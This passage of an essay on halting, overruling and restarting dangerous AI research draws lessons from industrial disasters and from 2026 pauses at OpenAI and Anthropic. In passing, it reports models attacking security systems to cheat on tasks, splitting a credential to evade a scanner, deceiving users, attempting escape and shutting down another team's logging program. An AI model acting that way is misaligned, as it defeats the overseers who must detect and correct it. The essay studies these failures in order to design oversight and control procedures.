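These accounts are from memory, and pilots who went around have a reason to remember the danger as greater than it was. Some unstable approaches carry little risk, while about one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. The 3% figure therefore does not mean that 97% of these decisions were dangerous, but it does show that a clear rule, a trained crew and a supportive employer are not enough to make people stop.

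Letting flagged runs continue can become a habit because it usually ends well. Suppose one in 50 flagged agent runs is dangerous, twice the threshold at which a researcher should halt the experiment in the earlier example. If she lets 30 flagged runs continue, she has a 55% chance of seeing no harm. She may reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the flags are meaningless.

#### The Chevron fire

At Richmond, people did recognise the danger. On 6 August 2012 the corroded pipe began to leak, and managers kept the unit running while workers removed insulation to find the hole. The pipe then ruptured and the escaping fluid caught fire. The fire endangered 19 workers and sent more than 15,000 residents to hospital, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015).

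Chevron's policy allowed anyone to stop unsafe work. Some workers recommended shutting down the unit, but none formally used this authority. One told investigators that he gave his opinion and walked away because "I let the head operator handle the decisions". Another suggested stopping to reconsider, but the managers present replied that it was an emergency and the job had to be done at once. He gave up because "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself".

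Workers at the refinery had stopped jobs over bad weather, missing protective equipment and skipped procedural steps, but they hesitated when stopping meant shutting down a whole unit. Researchers may likewise find it easy to halt a small experiment but very hard to halt the training of the next model, even if the policy gives them the same right to halt both.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributed such silence to deference to superiors, reluctance to delay the job, fear of reprisal and a tendency to go along with the group. It also cited a 2010 survey of 2,600 workers, mainly in oil and gas services, which found that they intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. The workers worried that the other person would become angry or defensive, and doubted that they could stop the work effectively.

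People who have the right to stop work and don't use it can also be blamed for what follows. After a fire in 1999 killed four people at the Tosco refinery in Martinez, California, managers there said workers should have stopped the job. The US Chemical Safety Board considered good planning a better safeguard, because a worker who stops a job already under way may have to contradict a supervisor while contractors stand idle.

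#### Deepwater Horizon

A blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people in April 2010. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the crew and BP's supervisors had misread a pressure test showing that the well was not sealed, and had continued working. They had accepted a harmless explanation for the result, and neither the government nor the industry had a standard procedure for interpreting the test. People who have explained away a warning will not use a right to stop work, however well protected that right is.

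### What might make people stop

Neither Blajev and Curtis nor the Chemical Safety Board tested a remedy by introducing it at some sites and comparing them with others. A couple of airlines told the aviation project that their pilots go around on nearly all unstable approaches, so near-complete compliance seems possible. But the airlines spoke off the record, and it is unclear what they did differently.

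The best-supported remedy is to set objective triggers in advance. After the fire, Chevron introduced a protocol for responding to leaks, and the Board urged other refineries to do the same. The aim is that staff need only check whether a leak meets the criteria for a shutdown. For aircraft, Blajev and Curtis think automated alerts could be the most effective measure. A trigger helps when junior staff defer to senior colleagues, because they can state a fact without challenging a colleague's judgement. It would also have helped on Deepwater Horizon, where people were free to invent an explanation for a bad result.

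For research agents, the triggers could be the actions mentioned earlier, such as switching off a logging program without permission. If the monitor pauses the work itself, nobody has to find the courage to do it. The limits must also be realistic, or researchers will ignore them as pilots do. A lead who thinks a limit is too strict should be able to agree on another with the safety reviewer before the run, but not during it. Blajev and Curtis similarly suggest that pilots might allow themselves ten seconds to touch down instead of seven if the runway is long and dry and the whole crew has agreed beforehand.

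They also recommend calls that pilots must make on every approach, whether or not anything is wrong. If pilots speak only when they see a problem, silence could mean that all is well or that someone is afraid to speak. Similarly, a company could require a researcher supervising agents to record every two hours whether the agents are within their limits. The work would pause if she made no entry.

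The evidence for no-blame rules is mixed. The Chevron worker feared blame, so a promise not to punish halts might have helped him, but most pilots had no such fear and still continued their approaches. Companies should make the promise without expecting it to be enough. Which decisions they review may matter more. A halt attracts attention because it costs money, while nobody asks about an alert that a researcher ignored without harm. Blajev and Curtis want airlines to follow up, without punishment, on every unstable approach that continues to a landing. An AI company could do the same for every run that somebody allowed past a limit, and track how often people halt runs that reach one. Someone outside the research teams should set the limits, because teams could otherwise improve their figures by loosening them.

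There is less direct evidence that leaders help by visibly accepting halts. Pilots already expected their companies to support them, and this did not change what they usually did. At Chevron, however, the worker stopped objecting because managers insisted that the job was urgent, so leaders can at least discourage objections. A chief executive could publicly thank a researcher for a halt that proved unnecessary. Giving the halted team back its lost computing time would probably help more, because the researcher would no longer be taking that time from her colleagues.

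### Anonymous reports

Some people who will not openly halt a colleague's work may still report it anonymously. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, promises a process for anonymous or signed reports of possible violations of the policy. Staff can choose who receives a report, from options that include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The choice of recipient matters because the RSO still approves relevant decisions about models, and an employee may want to report one of those decisions.

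Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, document the findings and protect people from retaliation for reporting. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

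The process covers only violations of the policy, but an experiment can seem dangerous to the person watching it without breaking any rule. "Promptly" sets no specific deadline, and the policy does not require disputed work to stop during an investigation. Anonymity also offers little protection in a small team. If only three people could have seen a log, the research lead can probably guess which of them made the report.

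Reports of past violations can wait for an investigation, but a report about agents that are still running should go straight to the security officer on duty. If she finds it plausible, she can halt the work in her own name and take the reviewer's place in the escalation path, so the person who noticed the problem never has to face the research lead. The company should also let the officer ask the reporter questions without learning who they are, because an anonymous message seldom contains everything she needs to decide.

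## Commercial deadlines and the power to overrule

Executives may overrule a reviewer who halts an experiment. They are most tempted to do so just before a launch, when the cost of each day's delay is obvious. They seldom need to remove her formal right to stop the work, because a deadline can greatly weaken that right without any change to the company's rules.

A commercial deadline can weaken a reviewer's veto by leaving less time for review. Suppose each day of testing finds a fifth of the remaining faults. Ten days then find 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89% of the faults, while three days find 49%. After three days the reviewer can still use her veto, but she has less evidence to base it on. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe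 to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

Managers may also start asking the reviewer to prove the work is dangerous, instead of asking the research lead to show it is safe. With the earlier figures of $200,000 for a day's halt and $20 million for the harm, a 1% chance of harm justifies a halt. A reviewer who puts the chance at 10% has a strong case, since the expected cost is $180,000 for halting and $2 million for continuing. But if managers want proof, they will overrule her, because she herself thinks the work is probably safe.

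The criteria can also change. When a model narrowly fails a test, someone will usually point out, often correctly, that the test is imperfect. Few people look as hard for flaws in a test the model has passed, so changes made during a dispute tend to favour the launch.

Reviewers may also depend on the launch, through a bonus or a manager who sets their team's budget. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. A safety team short of computing power can still object to a launch, but it can run fewer experiments to support its objection.

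### Davis-Besse

In 2001, a subsidiary of the power company FirstEnergy ran Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Early that year, workers at another plant found cracks running around some of the nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If such a crack grew far enough, the nozzle could shoot out and let the reactor's cooling water escape. In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to shut down for refueling anyway.

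NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year, but the agency never issued it. The two sides settled on a 16 February shutdown, and the company agreed to precautions such as running the reactor slightly cooler until then. In March, workers repairing a nozzle found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a hole about the size of a football. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the water.

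The NRC's independent inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had let the plant run past the deadline largely to reduce the financial impact on the company. He also found that the NRC appeared to have informally set an unreasonably high burden of proof, requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant. Under the official standard, the NRC needed only to lack reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the report and defended his staff's decision.

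The delay itself probably did little harm. The hole had been growing for years, so an inspection 47 days earlier would have found nearly the same damage. The staff were weighing the risk of cracked nozzles and did not know about the corrosion. People at the plant had more evidence of it, including air filters that had been clogging unusually often and a photograph from 2000 that showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. FirstEnergy's subsidiary later admitted that employees had misled the NRC, and paid $28 million under an agreement to avoid prosecution.

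The company's own investigation found that managers had focused on production and done the minimum to satisfy the regulator, and that senior managers' bonuses rewarded production more than safety. Putting production first was also a bad commercial decision, because the plant stayed closed for two years at a cost of roughly $600 million.

### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended that NASA not launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was well below freezing. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments, and rubber is slower to spring back into a gap when it is cold. On the coldest launch so far, with the seals at 53°F, hot gas had got past some of them. The engineers did not want to launch with the seals below that temperature.

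According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, NASA managers on the teleconference attacked the recommendation against launching, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Two engineers repeated their objections and stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Lund had presented the recommendation, but he joined three other managers in reversing it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a vice president in Utah signed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off and all seven people aboard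 died.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers, testified that NASA and the managers had expected them to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. The evidence was stronger than it looked that night. The argument had concentrated on flights with damaged seals, one of which had taken place in warm weather. The commission looked at all the flights and found damage on all four with seals at 63°F or colder, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was (7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21), or about 0.3%. An extra day would have been enough time to make this comparison.

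According to the commission, Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation to accommodate a major customer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to regard damaged seals as normal because repeated flights had survived them. She disputes the popular view that managers knowingly took a reckless gamble. NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches in 1985 because of seal damage, and Mulloy had waived it for each later flight. Vaughan's explanation is compatible with the commission's, since people under pressure to launch have more reason to accept a reassuring interpretation.

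### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). When it announced the change, Anthropic also said that tests were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

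Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A safety halt therefore depends on a business judgement, and whoever decides that a rival has caught up can rule one out. With several companies releasing strong models every few months, an executive could often argue in good faith that a rival has caught up.

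Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told Time that danger might now build up gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. Even a crude fixed threshold provides such a moment. Dropping the pledge also weakened employees' position. Under the old pledge, a researcher could have reported that training was continuing without the required safeguards, in violation of the policy, but now this might not violate anything.

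In Anthropic's defence, a pledge that could stop the whole company gives everyone there a reason to conclude that the latest model is just below the threshold. If Anthropic was never going to keep the pledge, dropping it may have made the company's assessments more honest. The company can also still choose to slow down, and it later delayed training new models by six weeks. But it could have replaced the pledge with a narrower one, such as a promise to pause for 30 days while outsiders examined the evidence. That would have been much easier to keep than a promise to pause indefinitely, and so more believable.

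### OpenAI's delay of Astra

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required sufficient safeguards for models at the Critical level even during development. The rule was still in force sixteen months later, on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level for cyberattacks. OpenAI slowed work on the model, as the framework required.

By 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI considered the safeguards good enough for release. In the meantime, it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The closest figure is from its president, Greg Brockman, who said the company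 paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

In its posts, OpenAI attributes these decisions only to "we". Under the framework, Altman or someone he designated had the authority to make them, and Altman publicly defended the pause. It is not publicly known whether anyone in the company opposed the pause or thought it ended too soon.

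That same month, OpenAI was rewriting the framework. According to Axios, most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is a good reason to revise it, but the timing meant that leadership could have changed the standard while deciding whether Astra met it. There is no sign that OpenAI loosened the framework to get Astra released. The changes it announced in August added requirements, including stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

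### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. No threshold in the Preparedness Framework seems to have forced this decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. Customers want an agent that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, but sometimes the obstacle is a restriction it should respect. Commercial pressure can therefore affect how a company trains a model, long before anyone discusses a release date.

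Jain explained the decision but did not say who had made it. As with Astra, the framework assigns that decision to the chief executive or a designee. The model was meant for both ChatGPT and Codex, and OpenAI gave up the launch shortly before its annual developer conference. Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model on the day the news came out, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI has not said how much money it lost by giving up the launch. It could still sell the original Astra, so it probably lost much less than a company with nothing else to sell would have.

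OpenAI still planned to train the base model further for later versions of GPT-6, so the decision did not end research on it. The pause that followed the DNS incident ended three days after the decision. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of one it was "holding back" until it had more time to meet its safety standards.

The decision may not have kept the model away from OpenAI's own researchers either. In The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but that the bar is extremely high "when we ship it to users". A model that hides its mistakes from users would probably hide them from researchers too. A company that finds a model too deceptive to sell should at least reconsider whether to let it write code for the next one.

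These two decisions are encouraging, but there were also commercial reasons not to release. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Releasing a model known to mislead its users would also have been a business risk. During the August pause, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused. A company would find it harder to hold back a model that was far better than anything a rival sold and that only a few reviewers distrusted.

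Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Even if governments took over that decision, companies would still have to decide what their agents may do before a release.

### The argument from competition

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among the people building AI that progress may have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both stopped. A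 company that pauses alone loses customers to rivals that continue.

This explains why pausing is expensive, but Anthropic also argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. That would happen only if the pause raised a rival's risk by more than it lowered the company's own, no matter how careless the rival already is. Suppose that over the next few months a company's model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if work continues and a 0.5% chance if the company pauses to improve its safeguards. A careless rival's model has a 3% chance either way. Pausing then lowers the expected number of disasters from 0.05 to 0.035. It would do harm only if it also raised the rival's risk by more than 1.5 percentage points.

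That could happen. The rival might use revenue from the customers it gains to pay for larger models sooner, and the careful company might lose its influence over laws and industry standards. But a rival that is no longer struggling to keep up might also take more time over its own tests. The careful company may well lose its position if it stops for years, but probably won't if it stops for three weeks.

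The events of 2026 fit this view but are weak evidence for it. OpenAI paused in August, although Anthropic had said that it did not need to, and released Astra within weeks. It paused again in September and was releasing new models by November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both companies kept releasing advanced models while calling for a slowdown. The companies could therefore bear the commercial effects of their pauses, but this does not tell us whether the pauses were long enough to be safe.

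An AI company almost always has a rival, so if competition were a sufficient reason to override a halt, it would justify overriding nearly every halt. Competition belongs in the estimate of *C*, the cost of a false halt, but it is not evidence that the disputed work is safe. In the earlier allocation, the threshold for halting the training of the next model was about 0.4%. If competition made the halt ten times as expensive, the threshold would rise to about 3.8%, and a reviewer who put the chance of disaster at 5% would still be right to stop the work.

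The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes Altman as writing in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He added that companies do not need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before giving the public confidence in their safety.

#### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay it credited to Altman, Brockman and the company, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. In it, they propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could change as safety techniques improve. They also propose a series of capability thresholds that a developer could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, so that more careful companies would not be at a disadvantage.

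The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. It has decided to publish its own progress. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that monitors can still detect what the model is doing.

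Perplexity scores would help settle arguments about which company is ahead, but only if companies test on the same text, divide it into words the same way, and keep it out of their training data. Perplexity may also fail to measure what makes an agent dangerous. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue a goal more persistently, or to conceal what it has done, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were of this kind, so a perplexity threshold alone might not have detected them.

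The proposal gives no numerical threshold and does not name anyone to judge whether a company has crossed one. OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards will require some judgement. If each company judged itself, the same executives would decide under the same pressure. Still, a shared threshold that rivals actually observed would remove one of the main reasons for overruling a reviewer, strengthening her position even if her formal powers stayed the same.

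### Safeguards against being overruled

#### Separate budgets and reporting lines

Independent reviewers would probably have made the most difference to Challenger. The presidential commission found that safety staff at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters worked under the organisation whose work they were supposed to check, and that nobody had thought to include safety staff in the crucial teleconference. NASA later adopted a system of technical authorities, under which the launch would have needed the agreement of an official whom the shuttle project did not fund.

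At Davis-Besse, the NRC's separate organisation and budget did not stop its staff from giving weight to the costs of the operator, FirstEnergy. Different bonuses within FirstEnergy, however, might have led managers to investigate the rust much earlier.

An AI company should set its safety team's budget, including computing time, at least a year ahead and outside the product divisions. Reviewers' bonuses should not depend on a launch. It is hard to say whether these rules would have changed the decisions on Astra, since OpenAI has not described how it pays its reviewers. The budget rule might have given Leike's team the computing it wanted.

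#### Criteria fixed in advance

If NASA's launch rules had included a minimum temperature for the seals, Thiokol's engineers would not have had to defend a new limit in a single evening. But Mulloy's repeated waivers show that a criterion gives no protection if the person with the deadline can waive it. The NRC similarly set a date for the inspections but let each plant argue for a later one.

The Astra delay is a better example, because OpenAI had written the rule long before it knew which model would trigger it. For GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain mentioned a bar without giving figures, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had set that bar before the tests.

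A company should apply stricter criteria at once, but looser ones only to models whose training begins after the change. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge, but the pledge would have kept applying to any model already in training. That would have separated the general argument about competition from the decision on a particular model.

#### Written reasons

The NRC let Davis-Besse keep operating but did not fully explain why in writing until December 2002, a year after the decision. If staff had been required to write down their reasons first, they would have had to either list the company's finances as a reason or leave them out of the decision. They might also have noticed that they were asking for more proof than the official standard required.

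Thiokol sent NASA a page giving its reasons. In it, the company admitted that the seals would be colder than on any earlier flight and called the temperature data inconclusive, but did not mention that the engineers opposed the launch. An override should therefore include the objection in the objector's own words, the evidence that answers it, the name of the person accepting the risk, and the date the permission expires. The override should not be valid if only the time left before the launch has changed since the halt.

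A signed record for Astra would have shown who judged the safeguards sufficient and what any doubters had said. OpenAI could keep the sensitive parts private and still publish the name of the office that made the decision.

#### Notice to the board

The NASA officials who gave final approval for Challenger did not know about the engineers' objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Notice of an objection has to arrive before the disputed work continues. The person who objected should be able to send it directly, in case the managers' summary leaves the objection out, as Thiokol's did.

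This would have helped less at Davis-Besse, where senior NRC officials already took part in the decision and had the authority but not the photograph. It probably wouldn't have saved Anthropic's pledge, because the company's policy already required the board to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

When an executive at an AI company overrides a halt on a frontier model, the company should notify the board committee and keep the work stopped for another 24 hours. The extra day gives a director time to telephone the person who objected. In the earlier example, it costs $200,000 for an experiment with network access and somewhat more for a large training run.

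## Restarting after a halt

After most halts, someone finds the fault or finds that there was none, and the company then decides whether the agents may continue, without an executive overruling anyone. Under the allocation proposed earlier, any employee may halt an experiment with network access, but only a named member of the security team may restart it.

If any of several people may halt an experiment, the most worried of them decides, but letting any of them restart it leaves that decision to the most confident, who may be confident only because they have not seen the worst evidence. Somebody has also already had a reason to suspect the halted work, and there is usually time to find the right person to approve a restart.

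A difficult restart can discourage people from halting work. Workers at Chevron's Richmond refinery readily stopped small jobs but hesitated to shut down a whole unit. Under the earlier formula, a half-hour pause costing about $4,200 is worthwhile if the chance of a $20 million loss is above 0.02%. If every halt led to a five-day review costing $1 million, the threshold would rise to nearly 5%, and an engineer who saw a 2% chance of that loss would be right to let the agents run.

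The review before a restart should depend on what people find after the halt. Someone on duty who did not set up the experiment can clear an obvious false alarm within the hour. A longer review makes sense if there is a real fault or nobody can explain what happened.

A long review also needs a stopping point. Suppose a danger that would cause a loss *L* remains with probability *p*, and another day of investigation would find it with probability *d*. The extra day is better than restarting now if *pdL* is greater than the cost of the day. With *p* at 5%, *d* at 50% and *L* at $20 million, the day saves an expected $500,000 and costs $200,000. Once the investigators run out of ideas and *d* falls to 10%, another day saves only $100,000. The company should then restart the experiment if the remaining work is worth more than the expected harm of $1 million, and abandon it otherwise.

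### Reactors after an unplanned shutdown

On 22 February 1983, an operator at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey shut down a reactor by hand. The automatic system had sent a shutdown signal at almost the same moment, but its circuit breakers had stuck. Nobody noticed the failure because the manual shutdown had worked, and the plant restarted. Three days later the breakers stuck again, and the reactor kept running for about half a minute until an operator shut it down.

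That July the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with Generic Letter 83-28, which required plants to have a programme for analysing every unplanned shutdown and determining that the reactor could restart safely. Each plant had to set criteria for restarting, specify who would do the review and what training they needed, and keep records detailed enough to reconstruct the event. Reviewers also had to compare what the equipment did with what it should have done. At Salem, this comparison could have revealed the stuck breakers after the first shutdown. After a person halts an agent, an AI company should similarly check whether the automatic monitor would have worked.

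Nuclear plant managers usually decide whether to restart a reactor without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), often within a day or two of a shutdown. If they cannot positively identify the cause, the letter suggests consulting a competent group, such as the plant's operations review committee, before anyone authorises the restart. Under 10 CFR 50.36, only the NRC can let a reactor resume operation after it has exceeded a safety limit.

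The NRC can also require its permission for a restart in other serious cases. After workers found the corrosion at Davis-Besse, an NRC panel oversaw the plant for nearly two years. The company checked for leaks by heating and pressurising the cooling system without starting the reactor. The NRC allowed the restart in March 2004 and required yearly outside assessments for the next five years.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

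The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after one crashed in Ethiopia and less than five months after another crashed in Indonesia. The crashes killed 346 people. Investigators had barely begun work in Ethiopia, but satellite data suggested that the two aircraft had followed similar paths. The FAA let the model fly again on 18 November 2020, 20 months after grounding it.

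In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. After the first crash, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on the software, but the second crash showed that the instructions were not enough.

Boeing changed the program to compare two sensors, limited how often it could act, and made sure pilots could always overpower it. The FAA also required airlines to reroute some wiring, test the sensors, train pilots in a simulator, and fly each stored aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. During the grounding, simulator tests revealed a separate weakness in the flight computers that had played no part in either crash, so Boeing had to redesign more of the software.

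The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, signed the order to end the MAX's grounding after flying the aircraft himself. Boeing had wanted an earlier return and predicted one several times in 2019, but that December Dickson told its chief executive that the schedule was unrealistic. The FAA had delegated much of the original certification to Boeing employees, but it kept the final inspection of each newly built MAX for itself. Other countries made their own decisions. The European regulator approved the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines began flying it again in January 2023.

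The conditions set in 2020 for returning the Boeing 737 MAX to service mainly concerned the flight controls and did not fix problems in Boeing's factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it.

Restarting an AI experiment should not take as long as the 20 months Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded in the US, since an AI company can run hundreds of tests in a day without risking a crew. But the company usually both fixes the problem and approves the restart, which Boeing and the FAA did separately, so it has to separate those roles itself.

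### Five steps for research agents

Suppose a colleague halts the memory experiment because the agent has shut down a logging program that belongs to another team. The company could restart the experiment as follows:

1. **Establish the cause.** The agent ran short of memory, and its permissions let it stop programs it had not started. An explanation that mentioned only the agent's bad judgement would leave the permissions unchanged.
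2. **State the conditions for resuming.** The agent may stop only its own programs, and the monitor must block any attempt to stop others. The security team writes this down, with the pass mark, before anyone runs a test.
3. **Test them.** Engineers recreate the shortage 50 times in an isolated copy of the system. The agent must not stop another team's program in any of the tests.
4. **Resume in stages.** A few agents restart while someone watches, and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong.
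5. **Name who signs.** A member of the security team who did not set up the experiment approves each stage and records her reasons.

Fifty tests without a failure show, with about 95% confidence, only that the true failure rate is below 6%. At a 6% failure rate, there would still be about a 5% chance of passing all 50 (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to situations like those in the tests.

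The stages can reveal failures that the tests missed, but only if they last long enough. Suppose the repaired system still fails on average once in every 100 hours of an agent's work. Watching one agent for four hours has about a 4% chance of revealing this, while watching ten agents for 48 hours has about a 99% chance. If the company instead restarted 200 agents at once, it could expect two failures an hour.

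If the halt followed a breach of a critical security boundary, or if nobody can establish the cause, the head of safety should sign too. This matches the nuclear rules, under which a higher authority decides when the event is serious or unexplained.

### The restarts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped and resumed research in 2026. The most important restart followed OpenAI's September pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's confirmation that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models had resumed on 1 October. OpenAI described its new controls on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Nolan (2026) reports Anthropic's pause in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

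| Work | Stopped | Resumed | Condition for resuming | Evidence published | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of OpenAI's long-horizon model | Date not given | Several weeks before 20 July, with limited access | New tests based on past failures, further training, and a monitor that follows whole sessions | Replays of past failures, without figures | Nobody named |
| OpenAI's frontier models on research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | About 20 July | Job by job; many Astra and cyber jobs still paused on 18 August | Stronger isolation and network controls | Description of the controls | Nobody named |
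| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment | After the July incident; date not given | After two weeks | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring | Description of the controls | Nobody named |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by 18 August | 28 August | Smaller runs to check behaviour and safeguards, and more evidence of alignment | Statement that new requirements were in place; tests of Astra | Nobody named |
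| Training and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models | After 20 September | 1 October, without internet access | Repair of the flaw and additional safeguards | Results of attempts by OpenAI's agents to escape | None reported |
| Training of some unreleased Anthropic models | After incidents reported in late July; date not reported | After several weeks; date not reported | None reported | Description of new controls | None reported |

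After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on its new infrastructure controls. A briefing lets the committee object, but does not show that it approved anything.

#### The long-horizon model

OpenAI's handling of the long-horizon model came closest to the steps above. The company built tests from the failures it had seen, including one in which the model split an access credential into two pieces so that a scanner would not detect it. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained this model to remember them better.

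OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures and reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. It did not give the number of replays or the share caught, and noted that a replay does not always lead the model to attempt the same thing again. It rated all the missed actions as low severity. In one of them, the model issued a command to kill every program it had permission to kill in its computing environment, which was harmless mainly because the command timed out before it could run. Whoever rates severity after a test can therefore decide whether the safeguards pass, so a company should agree on the ratings beforehand and base them on what the action could have done.

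#### The August restarts

When OpenAI moved paused jobs to more secure environments in August, it prioritized safety and alignment work. This was sensible because that work could produce evidence about whether the other jobs were safe to resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that many Astra and cyber-related jobs stayed paused until they could meet the tougher requirements, rather than resuming automatically at a deadline.

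OpenAI published its conditions for the largest run ten days before restarting it, so outsiders could compare the promise with the result. On 1 September, it reported a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very difficult tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The result of the restart is hard to judge from this test, because the run was for future versions of Astra and training can change how a model behaves. GPT-6.1 Astra later proved more deceptive than Astra, according to the report quoted by thezvi. It is not publicly known whether this run produced GPT-6.1 Astra, but the example shows why a company should repeat such tests on checkpoints during a run.

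#### The October restart

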